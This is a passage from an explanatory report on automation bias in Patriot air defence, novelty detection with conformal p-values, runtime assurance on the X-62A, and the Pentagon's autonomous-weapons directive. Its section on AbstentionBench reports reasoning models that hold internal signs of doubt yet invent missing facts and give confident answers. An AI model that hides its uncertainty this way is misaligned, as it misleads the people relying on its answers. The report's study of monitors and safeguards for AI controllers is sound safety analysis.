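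*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a similar task, identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

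The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about soldiers who expect a missile to land on them. The pattern is more useful for understanding the Patriot crews. They knew enough to run the system, but their training had not taught them the conditions in which it failed, which would put them near the middle of that curve. Their superiors had also told them that the system was highly competent.

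Knowing more about a system does not fully prevent automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Machine Failing* argues that experienced Patriot crews would still have had very little time or information to help them overrule the computer. This is a fair defence of the men who fired on the Tornado. It applies less well to the F/A-18 incident, where the crew could have checked the target's speed by pressing one button, though they had only seconds to do so.

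The Army changed its training afterwards. Crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for the battalion command centres and software to improve identification. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the two losses. Hawley disagreed in 2017, writing that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley's account is more convincing for that period because he had worked with the crews and Scharre cites no evidence for his remark, but neither account covers the Patriot crews of 2026.

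### Could a duty to flag have helped?

A duty to flag anything unexpected would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew saw nothing unexpected. Their display clearly showed an anti-radiation missile, the IFF query brought no reply and the rules allowed them to fire. The duty would have needed a trigger that did not depend on the crew's doubt. Before the Tornado appeared, the battery already lacked the unencrypted IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters, and either gap could have been that trigger. A rule could have required any battery with these gaps to report them, and to ask headquarters over the relay before firing on a single apparent anti-radiation missile.

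Under that rule, a real missile may destroy the radar while the crew are still waiting for an answer. Whether to accept this risk depends on how likely Iraq was to fire such missiles, which commanders and intelligence staff should judge, not a crew with one minute to decide. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.

A warning could also have come from the Tornado. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew had to know about the failure to follow them. The senior RAF officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. He also wanted each aircraft to exchange IFF signals with a controller after take-off. Both measures would work regardless of how much the people involved trusted their equipment.

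In the F/A-18 case, the false tracks had already been reported, but the recipients had no duty to warn pilots, tell every other battery, or decide by a fixed time whether crews could go on using automatic mode. Under such a rule, a named officer would have had to answer the first daily report from Kuwait. He might have kept automatic mode because of the threat of chemical weapons, but the crews and pilots would at least have known about the false tracks.

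Some evidence suggests that this knowledge would have changed what crews did. Riggs's sources say that on the night White died, another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second F/A-18 change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile on its screen. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and used the extra time to examine the flight data, then held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen apparent missiles at once and lost contact with its command centre. It had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but if one had been a real missile, the crew's distrust could also have led to deaths.

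## How a system can tell that it has left tested conditions

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no doubts to report, because their display showed an ordinary anti-radiation missile. A system that flagged unfamiliar conditions itself would not depend on the crew suspecting a problem. Engineers can build one by recording the limits of the tested conditions and checking whether current conditions fall within them, by measuring how unusual each input is compared with earlier data, or by using the model's own confidence estimate.

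### Written limits

Suppose testers tried the air-base gun at temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees, in winds up to 15 metres per second, against drones flying slower than 150 kilometres an hour within a range of three kilometres. A small program can compare instrument readings with these limits several times a second and raise a flag when a reading falls outside them. The program contains no learned model, so engineers can read it and test it thoroughly. It can also catch some unapproved use. If the approved arc covers only the sky, pointing the camera at the road for any reason will trigger the flag.

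Limits can also cover the length and area of a mission. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), of the research centre CNA, list 565 questions that developers and commanders should ask about an autonomous system. Some concern missions that run so long or range so far that the prior risk assessment no longer applies. The Pentagon's directive legally requires the weapon to stop or seek an operator's input at limits of this kind.

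Some limits are easy to write but hard to check. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of an AI pilot, restricts the flights to a set altitude band, a formation of two aircraft and an environment with no adversary. An altimeter can check the altitude, but no instrument measures whether an adversary is present. A limit on target class has a different weakness, because checking it usually relies on the model's own label for the target.

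A combination of conditions can also be new even when every reading is within its limits. Four conditions with five levels each make 625 combinations, and testers may have tried sixty. They may have tested low sun and wet snow separately but never together. The paramotor is an even harder case because it flies slowly, in fine weather, and well inside three kilometres, so it passes every check on the list.

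### Measuring how unusual an input is

To recognize the paramotor as unfamiliar, the software needs to compare it with the model's training data. A novelty score, s(x), gives each input x a number that is higher for more unusual inputs. One way to compute it is to take the internal numbers that the model produces just before it assigns a label, and measure their distance from those of the nearest training example. The system raises a flag when s(x) exceeds a threshold.

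The difficulty is choosing the threshold, since a score of 7.3 means nothing by itself. A method called conformal inference gives the score a scale. Engineers set aside n ordinary inputs that they did not use to build the score, called the calibration set, and compute s for each. For a new input x they then calculate a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

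If there are 999 calibration inputs and only three score at least as high as the paramotor, its p-value is (1 + 3) / (999 + 1), or 0.004. If the system flags any p-value of 0.05 or less, the screen shows a flag.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with this formula, an ordinary new input has at most a 5 percent chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or lower. (In the paper, low scores are the unusual ones, so the inequality points the other way.) An ordinary input is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 50 in 1,000 chance of being among the top fifty. This guarantee holds for any model and any score, which makes it useful when nobody can explain how the model works.

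The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. A random score would satisfy it while flagging only about 5 percent of paramotors. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs, so a team that wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 of them.

Even then, the promised rate is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Bates and colleagues stress that a user has only one set and may be unlucky with it. With 999 independent calibration inputs and a target of 0.1 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance that the real rate is above 0.3 percent. Their stricter version gives each user a stated level of confidence in the rate, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

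A more serious problem is the assumption that ordinary inputs in the field resemble the calibration set. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses the same kind of p-value to check computer-generated designs, states the usual condition that the calibration inputs and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the odds of seeing them. Combat can break this condition. If engineers calibrated the gun in spring, August dust may raise the score of everything in the sky. The flags are then correct in that nobody tested the gun in dust, but the model may still recognise drones well. Successive video frames are also not exchangeable with scattered test images, so one odd-looking bird can set off hundreds of flags in a row. The condition can also fail because an enemy chooses what to send, perhaps after watching what the gun ignores.

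Statisticians have extended the method to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each stays the same. The usual correction gives more weight to the calibration inputs that have become more common. This requires estimating how the mix has changed, which is hard in the first hours of a battle. The correction also can't help with a type of aircraft that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

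Software can also monitor the whole stream of inputs over hours or days. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) recommends tracking changes in the inputs (data drift) and in the model's performance (model drift). Measuring performance requires the correct answers, which often arrive late, so the document advises keeping logs and sending them to engineers who know the field.

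A gun that normally flags 500 inputs in 10,000 and suddenly flags 1,500 has almost certainly met new conditions. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool many p-values into one result. Because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, a set that is unrepresentative by chance skews them in the same direction. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gave one 20.5 percent of the time. Ten paramotors would also go unnoticed in the total, because they would add at most ten flags to the usual 500.

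### Nine true flags and five hundred false ones

A detector with good percentages can still be almost useless to a crew. Suppose the gun processes 10,000 inputs an hour, and 10 of them, the paramotors, are outside tested conditions. At a sensitive setting, the detector catches 90 percent of the paramotors, or 9, and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other 9,990 inputs, or about 500. At a quiet setting, it catches 60 percent, or 6, and raises false alarms on 0.1 percent, or about 10.

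| | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
| True flags an hour | 9 | 6 |
| Missed inputs an hour | 1 | 4 |
| False flags an hour | About 500 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are true | 1.8% | About 38% |
| Average time between flags | 7 seconds | Nearly 4 minutes |

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Only a better score, or more information, can reduce both.

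*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If the gunner did this without being able to tell true flags from false ones, she would act on 1.8 percent of the flags at the sensitive setting, which would include one true flag about every six hours. At the quiet setting, she would act on about two true flags an hour, even though the detector misses four times as many inputs.

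Operators who can see the situation for themselves may do better. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied nearly 500 collision warnings at five control centres. About 45 percent were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers could see the traffic on their own screens and often acted before the warning came. Their alarms were also much more reliable than the sensitive setting's 1.8 percent, so the result gives little reassurance about a gunner who sees a flag every seven seconds. The Patriot battery that did nothing when fifteen apparent missiles appeared is a wartime example of lost trust, though only one case.

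The right setting depends on how much work or delay each flag causes. In 1980 the missile-warning officers could hold a dozen routine conferences a day because the first step took so little effort. A gun that holds fire for forty seconds after each flag would need to hold fire for more than five and a half hours in every hour at the sensitive setting, and for less than eleven minutes at the quiet one. A flag that only saves an image for the engineers causes almost no work or delay, so a system could use the sensitive setting for logging and the quiet one for interrupting the crew.

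A second sensor can reduce the number of false flags. If the camera and the radar each had a separate detector at the sensitive setting, and the gun interrupted the crew only when both raised a flag, there would be about eight true flags an hour and 25 false ones. This assumes the two detectors err independently. Dust that disrupts the camera may not affect the radar, but a flock of birds could easily produce unusual readings on both.

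### The model's own uncertainty

An image classifier already produces a percentage for its chosen label, so engineers can treat a low percentage as a flag without adding anything to the system. This catches many blurred or ambiguous images, but it misses the paramotor, which the classifier labels "hostile drone" at 91 percent. Some developers train several models separately and raise a flag when they disagree, but models that learned from the same images may all make the same mistake.

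A language model can express doubt in words. If asked which brigade owns the trucks in a photograph, it could reply that no markings are visible, or ask for another image. Researchers call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures it with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise and some lacked an essential fact. The researchers created some of the questions by removing everything except the final question from ordinary maths and science problems. A model passed if it replied that it did not know, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

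The study covered 20 models, most of them from 2024. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were barely more reliable at abstaining than smaller ones. When models abstained, they were usually right to. In the terms of the table above, they resembled a detector with few false alarms and a poor detection rate.

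Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Surprisingly, they abstained 24 percent less on average, even on maths and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention did not change on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. The intermediate steps often contained doubts, and sometimes an invented value for the missing fact, before the model gave a definite answer.

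The researchers suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards correct final answers and offers little reward for recognising that a question has none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, reporting that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it in their answers. If so, a separate program that reads the model's internal state might flag an unsolvable problem when the model's reply does not, although the program would need its own calibration data.

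Small differences between models in these numbers mean little, because another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88 percent of the time. The models are also old by the standards of 2026, and their successors may abstain more or less often. But accuracy and abstention will probably remain separate abilities, so a buyer who has tested only accuracy doesn't know how often a model will ask for help. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, described the situations that call for abstention. An armed force could easily add such a prompt, then measure its effect using questions from its own work with key facts removed.

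### Runtime assurance

The methods described so far only produce flags. Runtime assurance adds an automatic response, which relies on three parts. A monitor tracks the system's condition. A switching rule determines when the main controller, which may be an AI, must give up control. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, then takes over. The switch must happen while the backup can still succeed. If an aircraft is diving towards the ground, for example, the backup must take over while there is still room to pull up.

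The best-known test of this design with a machine-learning pilot used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and, later, to fly under AI control. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, its monitor checks more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. Engineers had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed AI. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, called the AI pilots "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

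AI agents first flew the jet in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts twelve flights that month, all against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported "some differences" from the simulations but no major issues. In September 2023 the AI flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights.

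This is good evidence that the AI did nothing alarming enough for a pilot to intervene. It doesn't show how often the automatic trips disconnected the AI, and Kohler gives no figure. Aerospace America reports that the pilots never had to take over in the dogfights. If that includes handovers that the computer started, there were no trips in those dogfights, but it is still unclear whether there were any on the earlier flights.

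Pilots also noticed a problem without a safety limit being triggered. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the contractors, describes rules for calling off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. According to the account, pilots noticed in early flights that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule for slowing the approach, and engineers built it into the training. A monitor that checked only altitude and separation would not have detected the behaviour until the aircraft were almost too close.

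The safety trips let engineers change the X-62A's AI quickly. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and Aerospace America reports that it often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. Each change could invalidate earlier tests, but safety depended on the trips and the two people on board, so nobody had to prove first that the new software was safe. A combat drone has no safety pilot to take control, so its designers need a backup controller that can finish the job alone.

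Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a backup of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, called Guardrails, reduces the pilot's control gradually. Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current position and finds the smallest safety margin along the way, which can be written as h. A positive h means that the aircraft can still turn away without breaking a limit. The computer then mixes the two commands:

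command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the system intervenes. If β is 1, the backup gets about 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3, 61 percent at a margin of 0.5, and all of it at a margin of zero or less.

A human pilot, not an AI, flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, Guardrails kept the jet above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and inside a virtual fence. Singletary and colleagues count every scenario as a success, although the g-force overshot its limit by fractions of a g and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor. The overshoots occurred because the mathematical proof of safety applies to a simplified aircraft, a single point with no wind, whose controls respond more smoothly than the real ones do. The proof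 applies to the real jet only to the extent that the model matches it. Singletary also runs a company that sells such safety software, which is a reason to want independent tests.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related safety filter that supervised a neural network as it flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School used the real jet to test safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports the tests but gives no count of violations or interventions.

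The X-62A has been tested in conditions much less demanding than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that its tests did not yet include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has since narrowed. In April 2026, an AI in a second test programme used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target.

Another recent project, Have Remy, tried to measure whether an AI pilot still behaves as it did in testing. During 2025, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on AI agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America explains that the developers trained the agents in simplified, randomised simulations and hoped the skills would carry over to the real jet. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company's statement that students flew more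 than 100 test points and gave feedback on algorithms that check how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. Such a check could catch odd behaviour in familiar conditions. But the statement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the company's claim that the agents "can be safely monitored" is hard to assess.

Runtime assurance also protects only against what its limits describe. The X-62A's trips keep the aircraft flyable, but an AI could attack the wrong aircraft at a permitted altitude and speed without setting off any of them. Guardrails can correct steering by blending commands, but this wouldn't work for a decision to shoot because a missile can't be partly launched. The air-base gun needs a hard switch that acts before it fires, and its simplest backup is to hold fire. The rules of engagement should set how long it waits for the crew's answer.

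### What no detector can promise

Testers can estimate a false-alarm rate because they have plenty of ordinary inputs, but they have no sample of things nobody thought of. The 90 percent detection rate in the example above would have to come from unusual objects that testers chose, such as kites, balloons and a paramotor. If the detector caught all of 300 such objects, the testers could be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of objects drawn from the same mix, but they could not use that result to estimate how often it misses objects unlike those tested.

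An enemy who captures a gun, or learns how it computes its novelty score, can try out disguises until one gets a low score. The detector then fails most often on the objects the enemy intends to use, even if it did well on the range.

Even a perfect novelty detector would not catch the mistakes a model makes within tested conditions. If the gun's model mislabels 2 percent of the 9,990 familiar inputs it receives each hour, it makes about 200 errors on them, while only 10 inputs an hour fall outside tested conditions. Many of those errors will be harmless, such as labeling a bird a friendly drone for one frame. The detector would not flag any of them, so a gunner who says "that's no drone" needs the same right to stop the shot whether or not the screen shows a flag.

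## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a clear way for a gunner to switch off the gun if she thinks its target is not a drone. It doesn't require her to tell anyone afterwards. Its rules for weapons that operate outside their tested conditions apply to the weapon, the service that owns it and senior commanders, and no rule takes effect because of something the operator sees. The directive is department policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can rewrite it alone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days.

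### Which systems it covers

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The air-base gun is semi-autonomous if it fires only when the gunner approves the target, and operator-supervised if it fires unless she stops it. Patriot could be either, depending on its mode.

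A weapon can cross this line in the middle of a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A commander chose the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for each tank by themselves. The article calls the directive vague about how tightly bounded a target group must be. The directive does state that a general class, such as every tank of a particular model, is not a specific group, but it doesn't address groups that have broken up.

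The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Suppose a program that sorts surveillance images mislabels a bus as a missile launcher, and an analyst passes the error to a bomber crew. The directive does not cover that program, although its error can kill as many people as an error in the bomb's own software.

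*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. This would include software that directs a swarm by itself, but would still exclude the image-sorting program, because an analyst and a crew act between the program's output and the strike.

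### Stop or ask

For weapons within its scope, the directive sets a rule that applies even when nobody has noticed a problem. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Suppose a gun may follow a drone for up to sixty seconds and within three kilometres. When it reaches either limit, it must break off or get further input from the gunner. An armed drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must break off.

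The rule's weakness is what triggers it. The paramotor stays within every limit of time and distance, so the gun can complete the engagement as planned and kill the pilot without triggering the rule. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which is broad enough for designers to add a limit on novelty, but it leaves that choice to them. They could, for example, require the gun to ask an operator before it fires at anything with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

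Before formal development starts, the three officials who conduct the senior review must verify that the design follows the stop-or-ask rule. Their checklist for fielding does not include this check, though they must confirm that tests have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions. Weapons that don't need a senior review must still follow the rule, but these officials do not check them.

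### What the operator sees and can switch off

The display must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Such a display might have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 by reminding the tactical director that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode.

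Showing operators the system's status would probably not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a screen can correctly show that the radar works, the launchers are ready and the mode is semi-automatic while the target is mislabeled. The directive doesn't require the display to show the model's confidence or how unusual the input looks.

The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, go further. Engineers must build AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that can be disengaged or deactivated in the field if it behaves in unintended ways. These requirements cover design, and the directive does not specify who must shut the system off, when, or whether a gunner needs permission first. The crew would have to find the answer in its rules of engagement or local orders.

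The directive defines failure broadly, including unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and this definition would make a good trigger for such a duty. It covers an actual or "perceived" loss of intended function, so the gunner would not need to be sure that anything had gone wrong. But the directive mainly uses the term to set out what designers and testers should minimise. It adds that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and does not mean never engaging targets.

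### Monitoring after fielding

The service that owns a weapon must monitor it for changes in design or operating environment that call for more testing. It shares this work with the under secretary for research and engineering and with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester. The director also sets standards for the data that weapons programmes collect after fielding. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

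This general duty covers only design and environment. Only the checklist for the senior review includes monitoring data inputs and how people use the weapon. If a weapon is exempt from that review, this clause requires the service to monitor changes in the environment, such as snow on the ground, but not changes in use, such as a sergeant pointing the gun at the road.

The same checklist requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. That depends on somebody noticing the behaviour and telling the engineers, but the directive doesn't describe how either should happen. In Kuwait in 2003, Patriot crews noticed the false tracks and had the manufacturer's staff on hand, but the pilots got no warning.

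The offices meant to make monitoring work are short of staff or face cuts. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the chief tester's budget by two-thirds. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy and takes its definition of "robust AI" from that strategy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that, according to the Government Accountability Office, 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026, and the office responsible had filled three of its ten positions by February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These problems make the directive's assumptions harder to rely on, though they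 don't prove that any particular weapon goes unmonitored.

### What commanders must do

The directive's most direct statement about tested conditions applies to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as space. They must use these weapons in a manner "consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine" and approval.

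A strict reading would rule out using most weapons in most places. If the gun's testers tried sixty of 625 combinations of weather, light and terrain, a commander who insisted on those sixty would hardly ever switch it on. "Consistent with" presumably allows some judgement about whether today's conditions are close enough to those tested. For that, the commander has to know what the testers tried and what the crew is seeing now. He should be able to find the tested conditions in the test reports, but information about current conditions starts with the gunner, who may be six or seven ranks below him.

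The directive also provides no procedure for doubtful cases. If wet snow falls on a base and the gun was never tested in it, the directive doesn't specify whether the commander should turn the gun off, restrict it to semi-autonomous mode, or keep using it while engineers run more tests.

The directive is clearer about unapproved use. The general duty already forbids the sergeant from turning the gun's camera on passing cars, because nobody tested that use. Combatant commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval. If the sergeant let the gun choose and shoot at cars by itself, that use would need a senior review.

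### When a weapon needs a new senior review

An approved weapon has to go through both stages of the senior review again if a change makes it "substantially" different from the version that officials approved, so that their approval no longer covers it. The change can be to its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the countermeasures that planners expect from an enemy.

Four of the five items concern what people intend or expect. If the enemy surprises the gun's crew with a drone disguised as a bird, the intended targets and expected countermeasures have not changed, so no new review is due. A review may become necessary once planners learn of the disguise and expect to meet it again. The Pentagon might therefore never have to re-examine the weapon if the crew doesn't report the disguise.

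The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". The service that wants to use the weapon submits the request, so it makes the first judgement. It can ask a working group of officials from other offices for advice. Small changes could therefore add up. If each monthly update changed the gun's label on a different 2 percent of the test images, no single update would look substantial, but after two years the gun would label 48 percent of the images differently. The directive's wording guards against this because it compares the new version with the approved weapon, not with last month's software. The service has to keep a copy of the approved version to make that comparison.

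Some weapons need no senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against equipment such as missiles and drones, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number for slower methods
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against equipment
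- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The air-base gun is exempt under the first exemption if the gunner approves each target, and under the second if it fires unless she stops it. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt too, despite the losses of 2003. The second exemption has a practical purpose, since no crew can approve every shot when forty drones arrive together, but a crew in that situation also has the least time to question a label. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must require officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, and exempt weapons must still be tested. However, no senior official has to confirm that anyone is monitoring the weapons' inputs or use.

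In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who conduct the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, to waive it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still go through testing and must still stop or get operator input when it can't keep to its limits.

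### The missing report

The directive's three main duties for weapons in use can be compared with the six parts of a complete rule.

| Part | Stop or ask | Monitoring | Commanders' duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The weapon can't complete an engagement within its limits | A change in design or environment that calls for more testing | Any use of the weapon |
| Who acts | The weapon | The service that owns it | The combatant commander |
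| Recipient | The operator, if the weapon asks | The research under secretary and the chief tester, as partners | The senior reviewers, if a use falls outside an exemption |
| Deadline | Before the engagement continues | None | Before that use |
| Fallback | Break off or wait | None | Don't use the weapon that way without approval |
| Record | None | Whatever data the chief tester's standards require | None |

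The "who acts" row does not include the gunner. If the gun turns away from the nearest drone to follow a different one two kilometres away, she can deactivate it, but the directive sets no recipient or deadline for reporting what she saw. The stop-or-ask rule does not apply because the weapon has not exceeded a limit. The monitoring duty belongs to a service headquarters that may never hear about the event. Separate incident-reporting rules fill part of this gap.

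One defence of the omission is that a department-wide policy is the wrong place for a gunner's instructions. The directive requires each service to write tactics, procedures and training for each weapon, and those documents may well include whom to call. Outsiders can't easily check because many of them are not public. The directive could still have required every weapon's procedures to include a route for reports, just as it requires procedures for deactivation. Without that requirement, one service might find out that a gun mislabels paramotors while another service with the same gun does not.

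### The order to revise it

The 2023 text revised a directive from 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also said the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it "an inadequate response" to the risks.

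The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is much broader than the directive. It covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and sets terms for AI suppliers. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One sentence concerns the directive, which the Pentagon must update within 90 days and then review every year. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

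*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to legal protections. The memorandum's wording could tighten or loosen the rules for weapons that leave their tested conditions. It requires AI to be robust, and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Under the 2023 directive, testers need only confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the Pentagon copied the new definition into the directive, testers would have to examine how a weapon behaves when conditions change, which the current text does not clearly require.

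The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes. It defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but no order in the published memorandum uses the term. A classified annex, due on the same 90-day schedule, might use it.

### Gallego's objections

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed revision could weaken the safeguards against friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze those risks. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June.

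His most original argument is that an enemy would have a political reason to trick an American weapon with out-of-distribution inputs. If the weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. This is a reason to treat odd behaviour as possible enemy action until somebody has investigated it.

Gallego wrote before any draft was public, so his letter is about the danger of haste rather than specific clauses. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been briefed, and who would deal with civilian harm. None of his six questions was about what an operator must do when a weapon behaves strangely.

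### The case for faster fielding

In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test autonomous systems and choose which to expand.

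The armed forces' targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. An April 2026 revision suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems" and envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

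CSIS also argues that Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, while the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. It concludes that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The evidence for Russia's lead is less clear than this suggests, because CSIS also says in the same analysis that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. Still, an army that never uses a system outside the test range will not find out how it fails in the field, and waiting can also lead to deaths.

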